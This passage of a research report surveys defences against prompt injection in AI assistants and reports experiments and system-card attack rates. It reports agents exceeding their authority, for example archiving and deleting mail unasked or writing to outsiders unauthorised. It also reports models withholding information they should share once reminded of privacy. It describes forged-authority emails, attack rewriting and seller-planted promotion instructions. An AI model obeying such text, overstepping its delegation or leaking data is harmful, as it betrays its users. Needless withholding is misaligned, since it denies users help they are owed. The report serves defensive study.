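| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The assistant completed no tasks under the restrictive policy because every task required it to change something. Conseca let it complete almost as many tasks as the permissive policy did, and also blocked the inappropriate actions. This favours rules that take the request into account over rules that ignore it, though the researchers wrote the tasks themselves and the model they used is now old.

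The security test was also narrow because it used only one email, in which an employee asked for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the assistant forwarded those messages even when the user had asked it only to sort mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the assistant to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. Forwarding may have been right in that case, but only if the employee was entitled to the messages, which the request didn't establish.

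### Testing the rules against attackers who adapt

Most of these results come from fixed attacks, as did the early results for filters. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences using a language model that rewrote each attack over six rounds, based only on how often earlier versions had worked. The rewriting raised the attacks' success rate against the filter PIGuard from 0% to 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini, a small older model.

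Rules outside the model held up better. CaMeL gave the most protection overall, but it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of the five models. Progent, which checks tool calls against rules that a language model derives from the user's request, let through 7.7% of the rewritten attacks on GPT-4o-mini. The attack success rate against DRIFT more than doubled on each of the three main models, but only to between 1.5% and 9.0%. DRIFT uses a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, so an attacker can still try to mislead that model.

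Ma and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how much the user left to incoming content. In the most open tasks, such as doing everything on a to-do list at some web address, the content determines which actions the assistant takes. With no defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of these tasks, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more specific kinds of request. PIGuard still let through 54.2% of attacks on the most open tasks. Progent, DRIFT and a third system, ROPE, kept the rate at or below 11% for every kind of request.

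For many open requests, Progent and DRIFT permit only read-only tools. This stops an attacker's payment, but it would also stop a genuine task, such as paying a bill, unless the system relaxed its rules during the task. A low rate of successful attacks on open tasks may therefore be partly due to the assistant not doing those tasks.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent alone, on a small open model. It cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 25.8% to 4.2%, but it also cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. A handwritten attack aimed at the model that writes Progent's rules succeeded only 2.6% of the time, though the attack may have been weak. The researchers suspect that disguising the command as harmless also made the assistant less likely to obey it.

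The evidence so far suggests that these systems resist adaptive attackers better than filters do. But Narisetty and colleagues point out that no one has yet tested them as broadly as Nasr and colleagues tested filters and separation training. CaMeL's developers also found indirect leaks in their own system. In one, an attacker triggers a program error that reveals private information.

### Where the context comes back in

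A phone app has a fairly fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and the user can grant them at installation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which argues for rules outside the model, acknowledges that a general assistant has no fixed purpose. Someone must therefore work out what the assistant may do for each request.

The paper proposes software that translates the request into a formal policy and checks that the two agree. But requests and regulations use words like "sensitive" and "harmful", whose meaning depends on the circumstances, so the check would be uncertain. If a language model writes the policy, the policy may be wrong even if the software enforces it exactly. For example, when Ana asks the assistant to "Keep my calendar up to date", the policy has to either allow or forbid replies to the dentist, but she hasn't specified which.

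The assistant therefore still needs contextual judgement, but it can make most of its judgements before the mail arrives. This improves security because the model has not yet read anything written by a stranger, though it also has less information at that point.

Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of a user who asks the assistant to "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". Conseca's policy model cannot read the email, which might contain an attack, so it cannot predict which actions the tasks will require. A policy that allows anything a manager might reasonably ask for would let a forged email trigger the same actions, while a much stricter one would block the real manager's tasks. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest asking the user, or cleaning the incoming text before the policy model reads it. Cleaning would bring back the weaknesses of filters.

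Hiding text can also make the planner's decisions worse when there is no attack. One AgentDojo task asks the assistant to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions from the planner because an outsider could have written them. The planner judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password. This completed the task without breaking a rule, but a description such as "annual rent" might have explained the amount.

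Even a correct plan can receive a false value. In the travel-refund example, the quarantined model accurately extracts "approved: yes" from a forged email, and the program pays the refund. The email adds no instructions to the plan, so control-flow integrity holds.

A policy could require the approval to come from the finance system instead of an email. That would stop this fraud, but only because a developer knew where genuine approvals are kept. The trade-off theorem applies to outside software as well as to a model, because the software must treat a true claim and a forged one alike if both produce the same values and labels.

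The labels are another source of error. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, which would help distinguish Ana's dentist from a stranger using the dentist's name. But someone still has to decide which senders and which parts of a message count as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues found this step poorly specified in every system they surveyed. They report that the released version of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted, including untrusted data that a developer forgot to label.

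### A guarantee for part of the work

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the FIDES paper, responds to the complaint about lost tasks. It argues that the usual comparison is unfair because it compares a protected assistant that may not ask the user anything with an unprotected one whose actions, in practice, a person would have to approve. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, asks programmers to approve any tool call that does more than read.

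They propose counting the questions as well. Let $v_i$ be the number of actions in task $i$ that the rules cannot clear, so that the user must decide. For $n$ tasks, the completion rate with at most $k$ questions per task is

$$\mathrm{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{number of completed tasks with } v_i \le k}{n}$$

They also built Prudentia, an improved version of FIDES. It shows the planner which rules apply, so the planner can look for a way to do the task without breaking them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user answers one question instead of ten.

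The table gives the AgentDojo results with o3-mini. The last column counts questions across all tasks each assistant completed, assuming the user approves every legitimate action.

| Assistant | Tasks completed without any question | Total questions |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| The same assistant with labels and rules | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
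| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

By this measure, the rules make the assistant more independent. On a second benchmark, in which assistants had to post a comment or upvote a post on simulated websites, Prudentia didn't need to ask any questions, and no attack succeeded. Attacks diverted an ordinary assistant in 15 to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. Prudentia could do these tasks without reading anything other users had written, so it never had to trust their text.

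This arrangement is reasonable for Ana. Software guarantees that strangers cannot misuse her assistant in the part of its work that the software can check, and she answers questions about the rest. She may well have information that the software lacks, such as whether her dentist phoned yesterday. If she doesn't, she can call the dentist's office.

The protection then depends on her answers. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user will recognise and stop a harmful action, and they leave the design of the questions to future work. Vouching for data makes a mistake more harmful. If Ana vouches for a to-do list with nine genuine items and one that an attacker added, the assistant may carry out all ten. Approving each item separately would give her a chance to notice the attacker's item, though people who must approve everything tend to stop reading the requests.

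How often she has to answer depends on her tasks. Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as data-dependent, but the benchmark's designers chose that mix. Ma and colleagues expect typical users to leave details to the assistant instead of spelling out every action. Narisetty and colleagues consider tasks driven by incoming text the deepest open problem for these systems, because nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks software can secure. Their example is an assistant that reads an email and adds a meeting to the calendar if the email contains a meeting request.

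## Experiments on how well models judge context

Even with rules outside the model, a person or a model must decide what the user authorised and whether a claim in a message is true. Researchers have tested how well models make these decisions by examining whether they take unauthorised actions or reveal information they should have withheld.

### Forged authority

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took 150 scenarios from their paired-email experiment in which the user had asked only for a summary or a similar reading task. They then had one model attack another:

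1. The attacking model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the assistant's instructions and wrote an email meant to make a reply seem appropriate.
2. The assistant, also running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the email and either sent a reply or did not.
3. A judging model scored the attempt and recorded whether the assistant had attributed the claimed authority to its user or to the sender.
4. The attacking model revised the email in the light of that feedback.

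Each scenario had three separate streams of up to 15 rounds, and a stream stopped as soon as the assistant sent an email. The revised emails worked in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the originals. In the successful attacks, the assistant mistook text with forged authority for its user's own words. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian sent the best emails unchanged to other models, the emails worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases, on GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

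The 96.7% is the share of scenarios in which at least one of up to 45 emails succeeded, although the attacking model's first email worked in 61.4% of cases. The assistant was also at a disadvantage because it was instructed not to ask the user before sending, and its only tool was for sending mail, so it could not search the user's sent messages for the supposed authorisation. By the trade-off theorem, the assistant could not have told a good forgery from a true claim through more careful reasoning alone.

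In a second version, the attacking model was supposed to argue without forging any authority, for example by claiming that silence would harm the user. This time the assistant could ask its user when unsure. The arguments succeeded in 79.0% of scenarios against GPT-5.2, though Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat that figure as tentative because the attacking model sometimes broke the rule and claimed that the user had agreed. The arguments rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, although forgeries had almost always worked, which suggests that good judgement protects an assistant better against persuasion than against false evidence.

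### How far a delegation reaches

Models also exceed their authority when nobody is attacking them. In another experiment, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used 300 scenarios that GPT-5 wrote and people checked, covering email, code, project management and finance. In each one, the user lets the assistant handle one kind of request from a particular sender, without saying what this excludes. The sender then asks for something outside that scope. In 129 of the scenarios, the extra request is serious, such as deleting data or impersonating someone.

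In one condition this request came immediately after the delegation. In the other, the sender first made between one and ten legitimate requests.

| Model | Out-of-scope requests carried out, no history | Out-of-scope requests carried out, with history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

With the history, the models still carried out 93 to 94% of legitimate requests, so it did not simply make them passive. But those requests were within the scope illustrated by the earlier ones, so the experiment does not show how a model would treat a request that is both new and authorised, such as the first message from Ana's dentist about a cancelled appointment after ten about changed times. The models may have learned what the user wanted, or they may only have become less likely to act on anything unfamiliar. Abdelnabi and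 Bagdasarian add that an attacker who shapes the early exchanges could widen the range of requests the assistant treats as normal.

Their third experiment used 100 email threads. In each, a colleague forwarded a message from an outside contact and asked for both an internal task, such as creating a ticket, and a message to the outsider, such as one confirming a commitment to a supplier. The user had authorised the internal task but not the message to the outsider. The assistant had to work out from the email addresses who belonged to the organisation.

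| Model | Wrote to the outsider | Wrote to the outsider after the user said this needed sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 0% |

A single sentence from the user stating the boundary prevented most of the violations, and the models kept doing the authorised task. However, the user has to foresee the boundary to state it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also warn that an overly strict boundary would block legitimate work.

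### Newer models on ordinary tasks

Newer versions now exist of all the models in these experiments. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. They collected 44 documented cases of AI agents going beyond their instructions and built 286 tasks from them. In one example, a user asks which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some messages. She loses nothing important, so a test that counted only harm would record no failure.

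For each task, the researchers specified in advance which actions went beyond the user's authority. They left the agent technically able to take those actions and gave it a simulated user to consult. They ran every task with each model at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, for 6,864 runs in total. The agent took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst.

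Zhang and colleagues also compared 87 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task used a planted malicious instruction and the other used ordinary pressure to push the agent towards overstepping its authority in the same way. The agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with a malicious instruction and 23.5% of runs with ordinary pressure. The researchers suggest that safety training may teach models to avoid harmful outcomes more than to stay within their authority. The malicious text resembled standard injections, so the lower rate for malicious instructions is not evidence that these models would resist the forged authority described above.

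Agents that consulted the user before finishing a task exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. Asking may have prevented some violations, but a model that notices a boundary is probably more likely both to ask about it and to respect it. The simulated user also refused every proposal outside the agreed scope, which a busy person might not do.

A model's judgements about when to ask the user are a poor guide to how often it will ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) showed ten models a proposed action in each of 48 scenarios and let them choose between acting, asking permission, asking for a missing fact and refusing. The models then received the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, and could still ask the user questions. Every model asked less often when carrying out the tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked permission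 in 47.5% of its judgements but asked the user a question in only 4.2% of its tasks.

The second setting also hid the proposed action and never mentioned permission, so the experiment does not show why the models asked less. It does suggest that assistants look more careful than they are when a test only asks for a verdict. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes a similar gap for privacy. Researchers found substantially higher risks after turning fixed test questions into working environments for agents.

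### Deciding what to disclose

Researchers have been testing disclosure for longer, since contextual integrity began as a theory of privacy. In an early test called ConfAIde, GPT-4 revealed private information in inappropriate settings 39% of the time, according to *Loyal Agents* (2026). PrivacyLens extended such tests to agents' actions and found substantial leaks even when the prompt stressed privacy. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian cite CI-Bench, which tests assistants on synthetic data, as evidence that models comply with basic norms, though they think models still find a deeper understanding difficult.

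A model that never shared anything would leak nothing on ConfAIde or PrivacyLens, because both contain only cases in which sharing is wrong. Yi, Suciu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, therefore added matching cases in which sharing is right. Their enlarged version of PrivacyLens has 986 cases, each described by the five parameters of contextual integrity. The models answered yes or no to whether sharing was acceptable, and the researchers calculated two scores:

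$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct "yes" answers}}{\text{all "yes" answers}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct "yes" answers}}{\text{all cases where sharing is right}}$$

A model that leaks has low precision, and one that withholds too much has low recall. Each cell below gives precision, then recall.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Reminder of privacy norms | Encouragement to share |
|---|---|---|---|
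| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5%, 69.0% | 91.3%, 40.6% | 88.9%, 63.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.6%, 75.7% | 93.2%, 61.5% | 88.3%, 73.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.2%, 62.7% | 95.6%, 43.8% | 92.7%, 66.5% |

With the neutral prompt, the models already withheld between a quarter and three-eighths of what they should have shared. The reminder about privacy made them leak a little less and withhold much more. An assistant set up this way would often withhold information that the dentist's office needed. When encouraged to share, only Claude shared more of what it should have than it did with the neutral prompt.

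Yi and colleagues examined the errors and found that many of the cases were ambiguous. In one, an insurance agent sends clients' insurance information to a coworker in a Slack direct message. The dataset labels this inappropriate, but Gemini 2.5 Pro approved it, assuming the company allowed staff to discuss clients there. The description doesn't specify the company's policy or whether the coworker needed the information, so a person could easily have made the same assumption.

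The researchers then used a model to add details to the cases, as if the assistant had asked its user or searched a database. The best kinds of detail raised precision by up to 13.3% and recall by up to 22.3%. Some details nearly revealed the answer, such as a note that someone's record was marked "do not disclose". The experiment shows that models use a decisive fact well when given one, but a working assistant would have to find that fact first.

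### Leaks during whole tasks

Agents also leak information that the task does not require. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, Calendar and eight other applications. In one task, a recruiter asks for an update on a job candidate based on email and documents. The agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, finds a sensitive background check and includes it in the update to the hiring manager. The researchers had checked that an agent could complete each task without any of the protected information.

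The table shows five of the 12 agents. The same model appears twice because the program that runs it also affects the result.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, one run | Tasks with a leak in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
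| Kimi K3 in OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent kit | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates don't show how often agents leak information in everyday use, because Guo and colleagues worded the requests to encourage agents to disclose too much, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing. They also kept only tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol had already leaked something. The comparisons between agents and between types of information are more useful. On average, the agents disclosed 17.1% of the protected credit-card details and 29.4% of social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences.

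The agents were best at protecting information that looks sensitive in any context. This resembles the older view of privacy that contextual integrity rejects. An assistant like this would protect Ana's card number but might tell a stranger when she will be out of the house.

Small error rates also accumulate. CIMemories, a test of assistants with long-term memory, found that GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when the same prompt was run five times. GPT-5 leaked different facts on different runs, according to the abstract, which is quoted in Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026). Prompts that stressed privacy made models share "everything or nothing".

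### Longer reasoning, written rules and training

In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 agents that operate ordinary computer applications and found that they leaked information in 67.9% of scenarios on average. Leak rates differed by more than 80 percentage points among agents that were about equally good at the tasks. Missing evidence cannot explain most of these leaks, because some agents avoided them with the same information. The worse agents could therefore improve a lot without more information.

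More reasoning does not seem to be enough for models to judge context well. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, agents exceeded their authority in 19.3% of runs at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) reports that larger models and deeper reasoning also did not solve the problem in tests of what business assistants disclose.

Written rules help much more. When Pochampally gave three models an explicit policy in ordinary language, they chose correctly between acting and asking in 97.3 to 100% of cases, averaged over the two kinds of case. The few errors were unnecessary questions. This result and the effect of a stated boundary on the mixed email threads suggest that current models can apply a norm they are given. They are much less reliable when they must infer one from an instruction like "Keep my calendar up to date".

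Training can improve this kind of inference. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Lan, Inan and colleagues first prompted models to reason about which information suited the task before disclosing any. They then trained the models to do this better with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs, using only about 700 synthetic examples. Inappropriate disclosure fell substantially in models of several sizes and families, and the models still performed their tasks about as well as before. The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, which has human labels and covers tool calls, so the models had learned more than the patterns of their training examples.

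Other work has found that protecting privacy can make models less useful. Park, Yeo and colleagues (2026) write in *It Takes Two* that existing remedies often make models worse at their task, and that even leading models remain unreliable about disclosure. *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (2024) studied an assistant that fills in forms. Reasoning about contextual integrity made the assistant more useful while keeping leaks low. But when the researchers instructed it to follow one person's privacy preferences, it leaked less and also became less useful.

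*Privacy Conductor* objects that training also leaves the decision with the model, so it does not offer the kind of guarantee that outside software gives. Separately, *Loyal Agents* points out that ordinary norms of disclosure do not cover an opponent who probes for information to use against the user. For example, someone negotiating a price with Ana's assistant might ask a normal question about her schedule to find out how urgently she needs a deal.

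Lan and colleagues trained their models to decide what to reveal. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian propose training models to decide which actions to take, using pairs of scenarios that look alike but differ in what the user has authorised. This would directly target the weakness their experiments found in models, but they have not yet tried it.

### Assistants that act unprompted

Some assistants watch a person's notes and messages, then recommend a product or propose a next step without being asked. There may be no specific request to compare such an action with, so "Did the user ask for this?" is no longer a useful test.

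In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how a seller could exploit this. The seller controls only the text about its own product and knows nothing about the user. In that text, it plants general instructions for the assistant to promote the product, connect it to whatever the user needs, and offer help adopting it. The assistant supplies the personal details from information it is allowed to read. The assistant states no false facts about the product and gains no new permissions, and the user still makes the final choice.

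The researchers ran GPT-5 as the assistant in three simulated environments, with six other models or copies of GPT-5 playing the user. Each user had three products to choose from. The table shows how often the user agreed to the seller's product, averaged over the six simulated users.

| Environment | Neutral product text | Text with planted directions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
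| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 |

Connecting the product to the user's needs accounted for most of the manipulation's effect. In PARE, with GPT-5 also playing the user, directions that only promoted the product led to agreement in 43.8% of cases. Adding the connection to the user's needs raised this to 79.9%, whereas adding only the offer of help lowered it to 34.0%. The ability to relate a suggestion to the user's needs therefore makes an assistant's advice valuable and also makes the manipulation effective.

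The influence sometimes lasted through a conversation. In 25 further tasks, the planted text promoted goals such as taking on an unpaid responsibility, and the simulated user could raise objections for up to five exchanges. Full agreement rose from two tasks (8%) to six (24%).

A better assistant could catch some of these attacks. When the seller's product was worse and more expensive than the others, the assistant had enough information to tell, and the attack was less successful but still sometimes worked. When the products are about equally good, the recommendation may be reasonable, and the only problem is that the seller chose it. The assistant would then have to notice that text about a product was directing its advice. Wang and colleagues did not test defences or try to disguise the instructions, so a filter might catch many of them. They also caution that their rates describe simulated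 users choosing among products that all met the basic requirements. Real people may be easier or harder to persuade.

### Who decides what counts as a mistake

Every rate in these experiments depends on someone's view of the right answer. Language models wrote most of the scenarios, and the researchers usually set the labels or had a model apply them. Zhang and colleagues based their tasks on real incidents, but used only 44, all from public sources in English. Two people reviewed 35 of the 286 finished tasks. The test doesn't count unauthorised actions that the researchers did not list beforehand, so the true rate in these tasks may be higher than 19.2%.

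Guo and colleagues tried to avoid disputed cases by protecting a piece of information only if one language model, playing three judges with different attitudes to privacy, found sharing it wrong in all three roles. Agreement among the roles removes some borderline cases, but it is weaker evidence than agreement among three people.

In Pochampally's study, three computer science students labelled all 156 scenarios in the full benchmark and disagreed on 77: they split two to one on 70 and reached no majority on seven. Some scenarios came in pairs that differed only in whether the user had requested the action. For example, the assistant proposes to move a meeting after the user has asked either for exactly that or only for a review of the calendar. Without the request, every model's willingness to act fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. The share of the students' votes for acting fell only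 from 80.6% to 52.8%, and in eight of the 12 unrequested cases the majority still wanted the assistant to go ahead.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian count it as a failure if the assistant sends any email when asked only for a summary. The students might have excused some of those emails, and an assistant trained to satisfy the students would do worse on this stricter test. The stricter standard is easier to defend for an assistant that reads mail from strangers, because attackers also want it to take actions the user didn't request. But it would still annoy a user who agreed with the students.

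## Attack rates measured on the newest models

Developers publish how often injections succeed against each new model, usually in a system card, a report on safety tests released with the model. These rates fell sharply during 2026, and in some settings the best-protected assistants stopped every attack testers tried. But most tests measure whether an attacker can make a model do something plainly harmful, such as leaking private data or deleting files. A model can often refuse such actions with little information about the circumstances. Fewer tests cover requests that are harmless if the sender is genuine, like the one in the email about Ana's appointment.

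### The Gray Swan benchmark

Anthropic and OpenAI both report results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. It builds on a public contest that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, explains how the benchmark works:

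1. The organisers set up 28 scenarios in which an assistant does a realistic job by writing code, operating a computer through its screen or calling other tools.
2. Contestants looked for planted text that would make leading models do irreversible harm: send out private data, destroy data, compromise a system or make an unintended payment.
3. The organisers removed duplicates and selected 1,130 attacks that transferred well from one model to another, an average of about 40 per scenario.
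4. Testers run these attacks on a new model and estimate the chance that at least one succeeds within a given number of attempts, written $k$.

A result of "2.0% within 15 attempts" means that an attacker who makes 15 attempts at a scenario has a 2.0% chance of succeeding at least once, averaged across the scenarios. It doesn't mean that 2.0% of malicious messages work.

Gray Swan built the benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers, so some of the companies whose models it compares helped design it. The benchmark also uses a fixed set of attacks that people wrote against earlier models. A low score therefore shows that those attacks no longer work, but not how the model would fare against someone who studied it and tried again.

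### Results for Claude, GPT and Gemini

Anthropic ran the 1,130 attacks on its own models without extra safeguards. It tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses 1,810 attacks, including some from a later round of the contest.

| Model | Attacks in the set | Extra safeguards | Success within 15 attempts |
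|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 | Off | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1,130 | Off | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,130 | Off | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,130 | Off | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 1,130 | Unknown | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,130 | Unknown | 20.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 | On | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 | Unknown | 27.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 20.0% on the smaller set and 27.0% on the larger one, so figures from the two sets are not comparable. Other models can still be roughly compared by how they did relative to Sol. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's on the smaller set, while Astra's was just under a third of Sol's on the larger one. This suggests that Opus 5 resists these attacks better than Astra, even though Astra had its safeguards on, but only a test of both models on the same attacks could confirm this.

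The two smaller, cheaper versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, did worse, with attack rates of 30.4% and 43.9%. A company that runs its mail assistant on a small model to save money can't rely on the large model's results.

Anthropic tested the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 on a different Gray Swan benchmark, Agent Red Teaming. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Rates for rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 reached 92%. Anthropic has since retired that benchmark because several successive Claude models had scored at or near the maximum. The apparent improvement from 33.6% within ten attempts to 2.0% within 15 reflects both a better model and a different test.

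Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on the newer benchmark. Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model with added safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced their successors on 9 November.

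Google's system card for Gemini 3 contained no absolute attack rates, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic's comparison includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Anthropic warns that the model's result is not directly comparable with the others because contestants had attacked the model while developing their attacks.

OpenAI also runs its own tests with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 0.05% of the time in direct attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). It failed more often in indirect attacks, which come through tools or outside content. With GPT-6 Astra, the failure rate for indirect attacks fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so the 0.21% figure may understate how often Astra fails against attackers who work differently.

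### Why 15 attempts do not give 15 times the risk

If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A single attempt on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, so 15 independent attempts would succeed $1-0.998^{15} \approx 3.0\%$ of the time. Anthropic reports 2.0%. Other models show the same kind of gap, including Opus 4.5 on the older benchmark:

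| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (older benchmark) | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

Rounding explains some of the gap for Opus 5, since a rate of 0.15% would round to 0.2% and give 2.2% over 15 attempts. But it cannot explain the large gaps for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.5.

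A better explanation is that successes cluster in a few scenarios. If attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in only one of the 28 scenarios, the success rate there would have to be 5.6% to produce the 0.2% average. At least one of fifteen attempts in that scenario would then succeed 58% of the time, and averaging this with 27 zeros gives 2.1%, close to the reported figure. The real distribution may be less extreme, but for a given average success rate, any clustering lowers the average chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. It also exposes people whose work resembles a weak scenario to much more risk than the average.

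The same formula can be used to compare OpenAI's two tests of GPT-6 Astra. For the attacks that people found in a public contest, a success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts requires an average of at least 0.59% per attempt, and more if successes cluster. That is nearly three times the 0.21% rate for GPT-Red, OpenAI's own automated attacker, so the contest attacks seem to work better on Astra.

Small differences between the best models may be due to chance. If testers ran each of the 1,130 attacks once, a success rate of 0.2% would mean about two successful attacks. One or two more successes could account for the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

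### Coding, computer use and browsing

Anthropic also tests its models in specific settings against attackers who refine their messages. For coding and computer use, the attacker is Shade, an automated system from Gray Swan that improves through search, reinforcement learning and human advice. Shade gets 200 attempts at each scenario. For web browsing, the attacks come from professional testers, with ten attempts in each of 129 simulated environments.

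The next table gives results for the models with extended reasoning and without safeguards. The last three columns show the share of all attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | Coding | Computer use | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
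| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

A model's result in one setting does not reliably predict its result in another. Mythos 5 came second on the Gray Swan benchmark, but nearly a third of the browser attacks on it succeeded. Sonnet 5 scored worst of the four models on the benchmark but best on browsing. Anthropic's breakdown doesn't list mail separately, so none of these numbers is the rate for an assistant like Ana's.

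Results from successive system cards are also hard to compare. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, failed in a coding test. Opus 4.8 did far worse in its coding test, more likely because the test was harder than because the model is easier to attack. In a computer-use test, a single attempt on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

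Anthropic considers its adaptive tests generous to the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know exactly how a company has set up its assistant, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. In the coding test, however, Shade trained on earlier models before Anthropic used it against the new ones. Shade therefore did not adapt to Opus 5 itself, whereas a determined attacker with access to the model could.

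### The model alone and the model with safeguards

The products built on these models add further protection. Anthropic uses probes, which inspect what a tool returns and flag text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. Some products also offer "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack must get past both.

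For Opus 5, Anthropic counted the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken, model alone | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, with probes | 200 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, with probes | 200 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing, with auto mode | 10 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The browsing result, in which none of 1,290 attempts worked, is the best evidence that safeguards can stop hidden instructions. If those attempts were independent, the true success rate of similar attacks would be below about 0.23%, with 95% confidence.

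This result applies to the full system. Opus 5 on its own failed in 11 browsing scenarios. People who use Anthropic's Cowork product without auto mode get the probes but not the classifier, and Anthropic did not test that combination for browsing. The comparison also leaves out how many legitimate actions auto mode blocks.

### A mail assistant under attack

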